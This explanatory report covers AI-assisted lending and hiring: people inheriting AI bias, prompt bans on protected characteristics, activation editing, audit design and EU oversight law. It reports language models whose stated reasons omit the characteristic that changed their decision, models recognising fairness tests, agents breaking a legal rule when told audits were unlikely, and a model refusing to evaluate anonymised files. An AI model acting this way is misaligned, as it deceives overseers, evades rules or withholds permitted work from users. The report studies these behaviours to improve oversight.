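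In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had participants classify images in a simulated medical task, some with the help of an AI that made systematic errors. Those who had used the AI repeated its errors when they later classified images alone. The errors had nothing to do with gender or race, and participants had no reason to think them unfair. The experiments show that a tool can teach people a bad rule, just as feedback can teach them a useful one.

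In *When Bias Backfires* (2025), Ulrike Kuhl and Annika Bush tested gender bias in hiring. Their 294 participants made 60 decisions, first alone, then with an AI that favoured men or women, and finally alone again. When the candidates had similar qualifications, participants followed the AI 70% of the time. Only eight people noticed the gender bias.

Some participants also saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to change for the AI to make a different recommendation. Afterwards, participants who had seen no explanations favoured the same gender as the AI, while those who had seen them favoured the other gender. So few people had noticed the bias that deliberate correction is very unlikely to be the main reason for this reversal. The explanations may have drawn attention to the strengths of candidates the AI had rejected, but this is a guess. Decisions that favour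 the other gender are still biased, so a lender could not count on explanations to undo the effect of a biased tool.

The rental-bidding experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) is more reassuring. According to the paper's abstract, stronger racial bias in the AI and the presence of explanations each made people's bids less fair while they used it. When they went back to bidding alone, their decisions no longer differed significantly between racial groups, however biased the AI had been. This contradicts the previous section, which described the unfair effects as lasting after people stopped using the AI.

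Carry-over therefore depends on the task. Participants in the medical experiment probably had no rule of their own for classifying the images, so they had none to return to when the AI stopped. By contrast, most adults already have views about race and housing, and many know that they should not discriminate. The hiring experiment falls between the two, because people have views about gender but may not realise that a tool has changed how they compare similar candidates.

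### Biased advice without a ban

No participants in these experiments seem to have been told that the law forbade them to use a characteristic. Gaudeul and colleagues came closest by warning people that the generic system might lead them to discriminate. But they had also just asked the professionals which gender and nationality they favoured, and shown them their own answers, so a reasonable person could have concluded that gender and nationality were acceptable grounds for a choice. Afterwards, the professionals were divided on whether it had been acceptable to choose by gender or nationality, with average answers near the middle of a scale from "never" to "always".

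The results are therefore evidence about how people handle biased advice, not about whether they obey the law. The experiment did not forbid the use of gender or nationality, so there was no residual reliance to measure, and a recruiter who accepted the generic system's preference for men broke none of its rules. Recruiters and loan officers work under discrimination law, and 71% of the professionals said their company had a diversity policy. These participants might have behaved differently if the researchers had asked them to follow the same rules as at work.

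A ban would probably have had some effect, since even a plain instruction halved the weight that Engel's mock jurors gave to a confession. But the recruiters and bankers would have had a small financial incentive to ignore it. Based on the published figures, a recruiter who always followed the fair system would have earned about 62 cents less than one who always followed the generic system, and a banker 21 cents less.

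To obey a ban, the recruiter would also have to remove the effect of gender and nationality from each overall grade and judge the applicants on what was left, without adding their own preferences. Blanket overrides would not be enough, because they would still be decisions based on gender.

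## Language models told that a characteristic may not be used

The tool that advises a recruiter or loan officer is now often a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that reads and writes text. A lender can forbid the model to use gender by adding a sentence to its prompt (the text that tells it what to do), in the same words the lender would use with staff. Early tests suggested that this works, but later tests found large gaps between groups despite the instruction, and the models' stated reasons did not reveal these gaps.

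### A legal warning in the prompt

Anthropic ran one of the first tests on its own model, Claude 2.0 (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*). The researchers used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage or grant parole. They varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 versions, and recorded how likely Claude was to answer yes. Their "discrimination score" is a cue weight on the log-odds scale that compares each group with 60-year-old white men.

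Without further instructions, Claude favoured women and non-binary people over men, and people of other races over white people. It was less favourable to people over 60. The race gaps were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race.

Tamkin and colleagues then added warnings to the prompt. In one, they told the model that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences for the user. In another, they told it that the person's full profile was included because of a technical quirk and that the law did not allow the use of protected characteristics, and they asked it to decide as if those characteristics had been removed. These warnings eliminated most of the gaps. With them, the average score was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 54%. That average covers seven characteristics, so it could hide a larger weight on one of them.

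The model's decisions with and without the warnings had a correlation of about 0.92, so it did not achieve this by giving everyone the same answer. But the decisions had no right answers, so the researchers could not tell whether following the warnings made them worse. Each scenario was only a paragraph long, and rewriting it in a different style changed the average score about as much as the warnings did, so the result might not hold for other prompts.

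### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested similar warnings on longer, more realistic prompts. They took about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. Each prompt asked the model to decide whether to interview the candidate and included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fair hiring. One was the legal warning from Tamkin and colleagues.

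With a short prompt, the gaps were close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4, given the short legal reminder, accepted 79.3% of Black candidates and 78.8% of White candidates. When Karvonen and Marks named Meta as the employer and added job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, Claude accepted 64.2% of Black candidates and 52.9% of White candidates, although the prompt still contained the reminder. In log-odds, the cue weight of race rose from about 0.03 to 0.47. The high acceptance rates under the short prompt do not fully explain its small gap, because a weight of 0.47 would still have produced a gap of about 7 points there.

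The gaps were hard to predict. With the same reminder and the Meta details, GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by only 1.3 points but women by 7.9. Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer largely removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Every clear gap favoured Black candidates or women, and removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description did not change this.

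Karvonen and Marks conclude that instructions in a prompt are unreliable, and their results support that. But every realistic prompt contained such an instruction, so the study, like the jury experiments that Sklansky criticised, has no group that saw the information without one. The instructions may still have had an effect, and a gap of 11 points could have been much larger without them.

### Editing the model's internal representations

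Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove race and gender from the model's calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. They ran the model on texts about Black people and White people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents race, and the same procedure gives one for gender. When the model processed a résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This is a form of blinding inside the model, because the résumé still contains the name but the race and gender signal from it is roughly neutral.

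The table shows the average gap in interview rates across the four instructions, in percentage points. Positive figures favour Black candidates.

| Model | Short prompt | Meta details | Meta details and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

Some individual results were worse than the averages. With one instruction, the gap in favour of women in Gemma 3 12B rose from 3.6 points to 5.4 after the edit. But the edit also worked on a proxy, membership of an alumni group, which was listed on résumés without names. The models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap.

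After the edit, three of the four models lost about one point or less on a test of general knowledge, and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. Gemma 3 12B also accepted 67% of résumés with the Meta details, up from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias. But before the edit, the model had accepted only about 59% of Black candidates, the group it favoured, so the edit probably changed more than how the model treated race and gender. A lender can use this method only if it has access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to models such as Claude and GPT do not normally provide.

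### Tests in 2026

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison that Karvonen and Marks left out. The researchers had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format on a scale of 1 to 10. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female names. Women scored 0.162 points higher than men with the same résumé. When the researchers told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name, the gap was still 0.137 points, about 85% of its original size.

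Hoffstedde and colleagues call this no meaningful reduction, but their confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 40% to a small increase, and they tried only one wording. The preference for women weakened in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but strengthened in Llama 3.3 70B.

Replacing the names with a placeholder necessarily removed almost the whole gap, because the man's and the woman's files were then identical. Real applicants' files differ in more than their names, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of 18 models, found bias in anonymised résumés that contained subtle cultural markers. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the files.

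Many recent models show little bias in simple tests even when they are not told to ignore a characteristic. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of otherwise identical candidates for real job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black ones. Later models favoured Black candidates by up to 3 points or showed no clear difference, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

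These results are encouraging, but both studies used short prompts, and short prompts made the models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment look fair. The task can also matter a lot. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no difference in Gemma 3 12B's mortgage approvals between typically White and typically Black names, yet the same model had a gap of 10 points when it screened résumés for Meta. No published study seems to have tested the newest models on realistic prompts both with and without a ban.

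Developers also train models not to use protected characteristics, and this may have side effects. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes 6,600 sessions in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how much to trust a report they could not check. The description of the person who made the report affected the models' trust in it and whether they took the person into account at all. A lender's model could similarly discount what an applicant writes about their own finances.

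### What the stated reasons leave out

A loan officer who oversees a language model can ask it to explain each recommendation, but the explanation might not mention the characteristic that made the difference. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. Its stated reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one example, its stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that skills from a military career were transferable, and one of its stated reasons for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, was that his experience was mostly military.

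Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such omissions automatically. Their software changed one trait at a time in applications for jobs, loans and university places, and checked whether the model's reasoning cited the trait when the decision changed. In the loan task, five of seven models favoured women by about 1.5 to 3 points and usually did not cite gender. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision.

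Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, which does not prove that the background had no influence.

Some tools use a language model only to explain the output of a separate prediction model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), these explanations rarely mentioned protected characteristics, and when they did, mostly to say that the prediction model had not used them. But in a dataset about students, some explanations gave a student's health as a reason for the prediction even though the prompt said that the prediction model had not used it. An overseer could therefore reject a sound prediction because of a false explanation.

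### Running the same file twice

Researchers can show a language model the same file twice with only the name changed. A loan officer would notice the repetition and guess the purpose, but a model that starts a new session has no record of the first version. Researchers can therefore see which individual decisions change with the name, instead of estimating an average effect from different files.

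A single changed decision is still weak evidence that the characteristic influenced the model. When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed the names, the models gave identical files different scores 17% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. The decisions on some of the 63 résumés in Karvonen and Marks's analysis may therefore have changed by chance, and in those cases the models' reasoning would not have left anything out. Researchers have to run each version several times to tell chance from an effect of the characteristic.

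Experiments also need to show models the two versions of an application separately. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names and later asked about the purpose of the request, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases without any hint. They also ranked all four copies equally, as the instructions allowed, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat different applicants.

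### No bonus for accuracy

A model also earns nothing for a correct answer during the test, unlike a loan officer whose bonus for repaid loans conflicts with the ban. In the experiments with bans, the candidates' names were unrelated to their quality, and the models received no feedback on outcomes. The models that kept favouring women would have lost no accuracy by obeying, so these experiments do not show how well a ban would work on a cue that predicts repayment.

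A prompt can create a similar conflict by giving the model a goal that the law makes harder to reach. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant meant to keep costs down. The models were told that environmental law required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt included no penalty, ten of the models always chose a certified supplier. When they were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash chose one only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 48%.

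The rule concerned an action, so violations were easy to spot. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the stated reasoning mentioned the rule. A lender that told a model to minimise defaults and not to use gender would create the same kind of conflict, but a violation would be much harder to see in any one decision. The lender should probably leave the size of the fine out of the prompt.

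## Testing the person and the tool together

A lender that suspects its tool of using gender can run the same application through it twice, changing only the applicant's gender, and compare the results. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this kind of test to recruitment software, one decision at a time, and finds that the changes in individual decisions add up to the gap between groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. But when a loan officer makes the final decision, a test of the software alone does not cover the officer's judgment.

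### Why a test of the tool is not enough

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in courts and separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how it changes what judges decide. They conclude that tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. A biased tool may therefore do little harm if people ignore it. Making the tool unbiased may also help little, because predicting without using sex can leave the decision-maker's own beliefs about men and women in place.

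Records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, show how much the final result can differ from the tool's. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies for which the portal's recruiters could either check a list of recommended candidates or skip it and search themselves. They divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

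| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The tool's highest-ranked candidates | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters contacted slightly more women after checking the tool's list, mainly because the searches they ran afterwards had a ratio of 0.88. Someone who had tested only the tool would have expected them to contact fewer.

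Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the tool together were fairer than either alone. But recruiters chose which lists to check, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. The portal also hid names, photos and gender from recruiters, so the figures don't show what recruiters would do if they could see a forbidden cue.

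Random assignment solves the problem of different jobs. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a bail recommendation in a randomly chosen half of about 1,900 cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it (standard error 2.0), but were no more accurate. Because the researchers knew what the tool recommended in every case, they could also assess the tool by itself without using it to make decisions. They couldn't present the same defendant to the judge as a man and as a woman, but a lender that works from written files can do this with an applicant.

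### The steps of the audit

1. The auditor writes realistic loan applications, most of them borderline, and makes two versions of each that differ only in the applicant's name and title. No officer sees both versions.
2. The auditor randomly assigns each officer to one of three groups. Officers in one group decide alone, those in another use a blinded tool, and those in the third use a tool that takes gender into account. All of them work under the usual ban on using gender.
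3. Officers with a tool record a decision before they see the recommendation and another afterwards. Officers without one also look at each file twice, so that second thoughts don't pass for the tool's influence.
4. For each group, the auditor subtracts the men's approval rate from the women's.

The applicants are fictional, so nobody loses a loan because of the tool that uses gender. If the lender suspects that its current tool uses gender, the third group gets that tool, and the auditor prepares a blinded version for comparison.

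People who record a first decision may be less willing to change it. The auditor can check for this by letting half the officers with a tool skip the first decision.

### A worked example

Suppose each group makes 2,000 decisions about women and 2,000 about men.

| Group | Tool recommends: women | Tool recommends: men | Officers approve: women | Officers approve: men | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
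| Officers alone | | | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Blinded tool | 52% | 52% | 52% | 49% | 3 points |
| Tool that uses gender | 62% | 42% | 55% | 46% | 9 points |

Officers with a blinded tool produce a gap of 3 points, so the tool's use of gender adds 6 of the 9 points in the last row. Testing the tools alone would have shown a gap of 0 points for the blinded tool and 20 for the other. The blinded tool would have passed, although its users still favour women, and the result for the other tool would have overstated its effect on applicants.

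The 6 points measure how much the gap would shrink if the lender replaced the tool with the blinded one, which is what the lender needs to know. We can't use the subtraction to attribute 3 points' worth of individual decisions to officers and 6 to the tool, because officers may act less on their own preference when the tool already favours women.

Comparing officers' first and second decisions shows how the gap grew. Suppose officers with the third tool at first approved 1,040 women and 960 men, the same 4-point gap as officers working alone. After seeing the advice, they changed 100 refusals of women to approvals and 40 approvals to refusals. For men, they changed 60 refusals to approvals and 100 approvals to refusals. The tool therefore led to 60 more approvals for women and 40 fewer for men.

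Officers' first decisions, made before they see any advice, can also show whether they are picking up the tool's bias. If the gap in those decisions grows from 4 points in the first week to 7 in the fourth, officers have come to favour women more. The tool's effect might then continue for a while after it is withdrawn, as in the medical image experiment, where people went on repeating an AI's errors.

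### Which differences the test can detect

If *n* is the number of decisions about each gender and *p* is the approval rate, the standard error of a gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 2,000 decisions about each gender and an approval rate of about 50%, the standard error of the gender gap in approval rates is 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two groups' gaps is less certain because both gaps contain error, so its standard error is 1.6 multiplied by the square root of 2, or 2.2 points.

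| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for officers alone | 4 | 0.9 to 7.1 |
| Gap with the blinded tool | 3 | −0.1 to 6.1 |
| Gap with the tool that uses gender | 9 | 5.9 to 12.1 |
| Added by the tool's use of gender | 6 | 1.6 to 10.4 |
| Removed by giving officers a blinded tool | 1 | −3.4 to 5.4 |

The audit is evidence that the tool's use of gender widens the gap, but it can't show whether a blinded tool is better than no tool. It also doesn't show that officers with the blinded tool obey the ban, because the interval for their gap only just includes zero and also includes 6 points.

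For an audit to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 4.4 points for one group's gap and 6.3 points for a difference between groups. An audit would miss the 6-point effect in this example about one time in four. Detecting the 1-point difference would take about 78,000 decisions about each gender in each group.

These calculations treat every decision as independent, but each officer makes many. Differences in officers' overall leniency matter little, because each officer judges as many women as men, but differences in how much they favour women make the estimates less precise. Suppose officers' personal gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points. If 100 officers in each group judge 40 files each, the standard error of a difference between groups rises from 2.2 to 2.6 points. If 20 officers judge 200 files each,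 it rises to 3.9, and the 6-point effect is no longer significant, although the number of decisions is the same. Adding officers therefore helps more than giving each officer more files.

The percentages also describe only the audit's files, most of which are borderline, so the gap among the lender's ordinary applicants would probably be smaller. Reporting cue weights in log-odds alongside the percentages makes the result easier to compare with other audits.

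### Design choices that change how much people rely on a tool

A lender with only 60 officers could give each officer the tool's advice on some files and not on others, so that differences between officers don't affect the comparison. But Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this could distort the result, because how much people rely on a tool may depend on how often they see it.

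In their simplest model, someone who disagrees with a tool follows it with probability

$$J = b + a s,$$

where *s* is the share of past cases that came with advice, *b* is the person's basic willingness to follow the tool and *a* is how much that willingness grows with exposure. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.2. Officers who get advice on every file follow it in 30% of disagreements, which produces almost exactly the gaps of 3 and 9 points in the example. Officers who get advice on half their files follow it in only 20% of disagreements, and the tool's use of gender then adds 4 points instead of 6. With a standard error of 2.2, the auditor would probably report no significant effect, although the tool would add 6 points once the lender used it for every application.

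Raji and Liu describe two other ways the design could matter. People may follow a tool less if it labels too many cases as high-risk for them to act on, or if they see it make mistakes. An auditor who uses mostly borderline files could cause both problems, because the tool may refuse more applicants and make more mistakes than in normal work.

To see how large the distortion could be, Raji and Liu took the data from the Dane County trial and simulated several judges who behaved as the models assume. Changing how often each simulated judge saw the risk score changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results follow from the models' assumptions and don't show how real judges behave. The original researchers had found no significant sign that the advice in one case affected decisions in others. Raji and Liu reply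 that the original test only reshuffled the order of cases, so it couldn't detect an effect of the overall share of cases with advice. They also cite research suggesting that busy people sometimes rely on a tool more, not less.

Until someone tests these models on real decision-makers, the cautious choice is to keep each officer in one group and make the tool's advice as frequent, as strict and as accurate as it is at work. Keeping each officer in one group makes the standard error larger. A small lender could instead have all its officers work alone first and then with a tool, but it couldn't separate the tool's effect from the effects of practice or fatigue.

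### Proxies that matched files miss

A tool that does not see gender must give the same recommendation for two versions of a file that differ only in gender, so it would pass the test even if it relied heavily on proxies for gender.

*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a study by researchers at Northeastern University and the research and advocacy group Upturn, shows how much such a test can miss. Facebook had a tool that took an advertiser's list of people and found similar users. To settle a lawsuit over housing discrimination, the company agreed in 2019 to offer a version for housing, job and credit advertisements that ignored gender, age, postcode and several other parts of a user's profile. The researchers made lists from public voter records, so that they knew who was on them, and ran the same advertisement with both versions.

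Given a list of only women, the original tool delivered the advertisement to an audience that was 96.1% female, and the new version, which did not use gender, delivered it to one that was 91.2% female. Given a list of Facebook's own employees, the new version reached an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% for a list of random users. Facebook did not report race, so the researchers checked how many voters of known race were in each audience. The audience that the new version built from a list of Black voters included 62% of a large sample of Black voters and 12% of a similar sample of white voters.

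Proxies would probably carry somewhat less information in a credit model. Facebook designed the tool to find people who resembled those on the list, so reproducing whatever they had in common served its purpose, while a credit model only has to predict repayment. But the study shows that ordinary data about people's behaviour can replace gender almost completely. An auditor who changed only the gender on a user's profile would presumably have found that the new version treated both profiles alike.

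The auditor therefore needs more files, in which likely proxies such as part-time work or a career break change while gender stays the same. Some files should change several proxies at once, because details that reveal little separately can identify a group in combination. The extra files also show whether the officers use these proxies themselves. Another useful check is to run the tool on past applicants and compare the results for men and women who repaid equally well.

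Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped using the tool for housing advertisements under a 2022 settlement (Justice Department, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*). It replaced the tool with a system that compares the people who see an advertisement with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts the bidding to narrow the difference. The Justice Department said the court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 2026. The outside reviewer, whom Meta paid, recalculated the differences from figures Meta supplied (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). The reviewer could not see Meta's internal data and did not run test advertisements.

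Imana and colleagues ran pairs of advertisements, one with the new system and one without. The system reduced the differences between groups, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money. The settlement allowed Meta to narrow a difference by showing fewer advertisements to the group that had been seeing more. A lender that approves women more often than men could similarly close the gap by refusing more women without approving any more men, so an audit should report each group's approval rate as well as the gap between them.

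### When nobody records the protected characteristic

Auditing with matched files doesn't require data about real people's gender or race, because the auditor decides which version of a file describes a woman. Checking real decisions does require that data, and many organisations don't have it. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from using it, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names. Their method labelled 94.5% of people with few errors, and the overall pattern was the same among people who had stated their gender.

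Race is harder to infer. US lenders offering credit cards and car loans could not ask applicants their race, so regulators estimated it from surnames and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) reports that these estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, and that critics found the method exaggerated racial gaps.

They explain the exaggeration with an invented example. A rich neighbourhood and a poor one each have 100 applicants. In the rich one, 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B, and in the poor one the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assumes that everyone belongs to their neighbourhood's majority finds a gap of 100 points, because the auditor counts the 30 approved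 members of group B as members of group A, and the 30 refused members of group A as members of group B.

Chen and colleagues suggest using probabilities instead, so that each applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 70% of a person in group A and 30% of a person in group B. This gives the correct answer in their example, but not always. Suppose instead that the lender approves 80% of group A and 70% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the poor one.

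| Lender's policy | True gap | Everyone assigned to the local majority | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only income | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Also favours group A among neighbours | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The weighted method misses part of the gap in the second row because it assumes that neighbours from both groups have the same chance of approval. It can therefore miss unequal treatment of neighbours with similar incomes, which is what a ban on using race prohibits. When Chen and colleagues tried both methods on real mortgage applications, the first method generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning someone to a group. The weighted method tended to understate it. An auditor who has to guess people's race should report both figures and use matched files to find out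 whether officers treat similar applicants differently.

### Officers who know about the test

Officers who know the lender is testing them for gender bias will probably be more careful than usual. A gap that appears anyway is good evidence of a problem, but finding no gap is weak evidence that there is no problem.

Wilson and colleagues gave participants a cover story. They also took the unqualified fifth candidate from a third racial group, which made the comparison between the other two groups less obvious. A lender can hide its test better by mixing the test files into its officers' normal work. The files have to be convincing, and someone has to stop the approved test loans before any money is paid out. Officers may reasonably object to secret tests, but the lender can announce that it will run some during the year without saying when. Comparing the time officers spend on test files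 and on real ones would give some indication of whether they can tell them apart.

The auditor should also record what each officer saw. Wilson and colleagues had to discard 429 of 1,955 usable decisions because the simulated AI had not recommended candidates at the planned rates in the first round of the experiment.

### What officers say about their decisions

Asking officers whether they used gender, or how much they relied on the tool, can't replace measuring the gap, because Gaudeul's professionals and some of Wilson's participants described their reliance in ways that did not match their choices. An admission is more informative, especially if it reveals a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction could correct. One participant in Berendt and Preibusch's experiment, for example, evidently thought that discounting gender a little was enough. Officers who understand the rule and still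 produce a gap need a different remedy, such as blinding. The answers can also suggest proxies to test. If several officers mention "commitment", the auditor can vary details that might affect that impression, such as a career break.

Officers' written reasons have the same weakness as a language model's stated reasons, because an officer can nearly always find a lawful one. They are more useful when the files are matched. Suppose officers cite a short job history as a drawback in 24% of the men's files and 18% of the women's, although the histories are identical. With 2,000 files for each gender, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so officers must be judging the same history more harshly when it belongs to a man. A supervisor who read the refusals one at a time would miss this, because each would give an acceptable reason.

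## What oversight rules ask of the human overseer

European law relies on a person with the knowledge and power to correct the tool, and doesn't require the kind of audit described in "Testing the person and the tool together".

### The European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The exceptions mostly don't cover decisions based on especially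 sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. Gender is not in that category, so only discrimination law forbids its use.

A lender can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an officer approve whatever the tool recommends. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if the person has no real influence on it. The UK's version of the law uses a similar test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*.

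The EU AI Act goes further and describes what the person should be able to do. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the amended official text, the developer must design and supply the system so that overseers can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which is called automation bias;
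- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

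These duties do not bind lenders yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market by then will fall under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore keep using an older tool for years without having to comply with either article.

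Automation bias is the only human error that Article 14 mentions. An officer who adjusts a gender-blind score for gender makes a different error, and could do so while fully understanding the tool and feeling free to override it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on developers, neglects how a system's design and setting cause over-reliance. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is also no clear standard for when oversight is "effective".

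American rules rely on similar ideas. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a 2020 Washington State law that lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". The Loomis ruling in Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges keep their discretion.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

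Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that a person must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can tell when to trust an algorithm and when to overrule it.

The evidence Green reviews suggests that human overseers usually can't do what these rules ask of them. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants. The task itself is part of the problem, since an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring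 an impossible task.

Green's second objection is that a human overseer makes a bad tool look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

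Green also thinks the reasoning in Loomis is circular. The court wanted risk scores to improve sentencing, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had not affected it, and scores can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

Much of the evidence on overrides concerns accuracy, which is the wrong test of whether an overseer is handling a forbidden cue properly. A loan officer who rejects a recommendation because the tool used gender may predict repayment less accurately and still be obeying the law. Albright's finding of racial disparities in judges' overrides, which Green also cites, is more relevant.

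### Three replies

The first reply is that better design could make oversight work. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, and mentions experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after recording a preliminary decision. But that remedy addresses over-reliance on the algorithm. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment stated their preferences before they saw any advice and then hardly followed it, yet their preferences still influenced their choices. Asking a loan officer to decide first might protect applicants from the tool's bias but not from the officer's own.

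Green also argues that even perfect oversight would not justify some tools. If police should not be tracking people with facial recognition at all, a reviewer who catches every false match only makes the practice easier to defend. This argument matters less for lending, where few people object to predicting repayment itself.

The second reply is that people do catch errors. Green cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its mistakes. People can also have information that a tool lacks, such as whether a defendant has shown remorse. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk scores, with little evidence on when this improves decisions. Discrimination is harder to catch than a data error, because one wrongly refused woman looks much like any other refused applicant.

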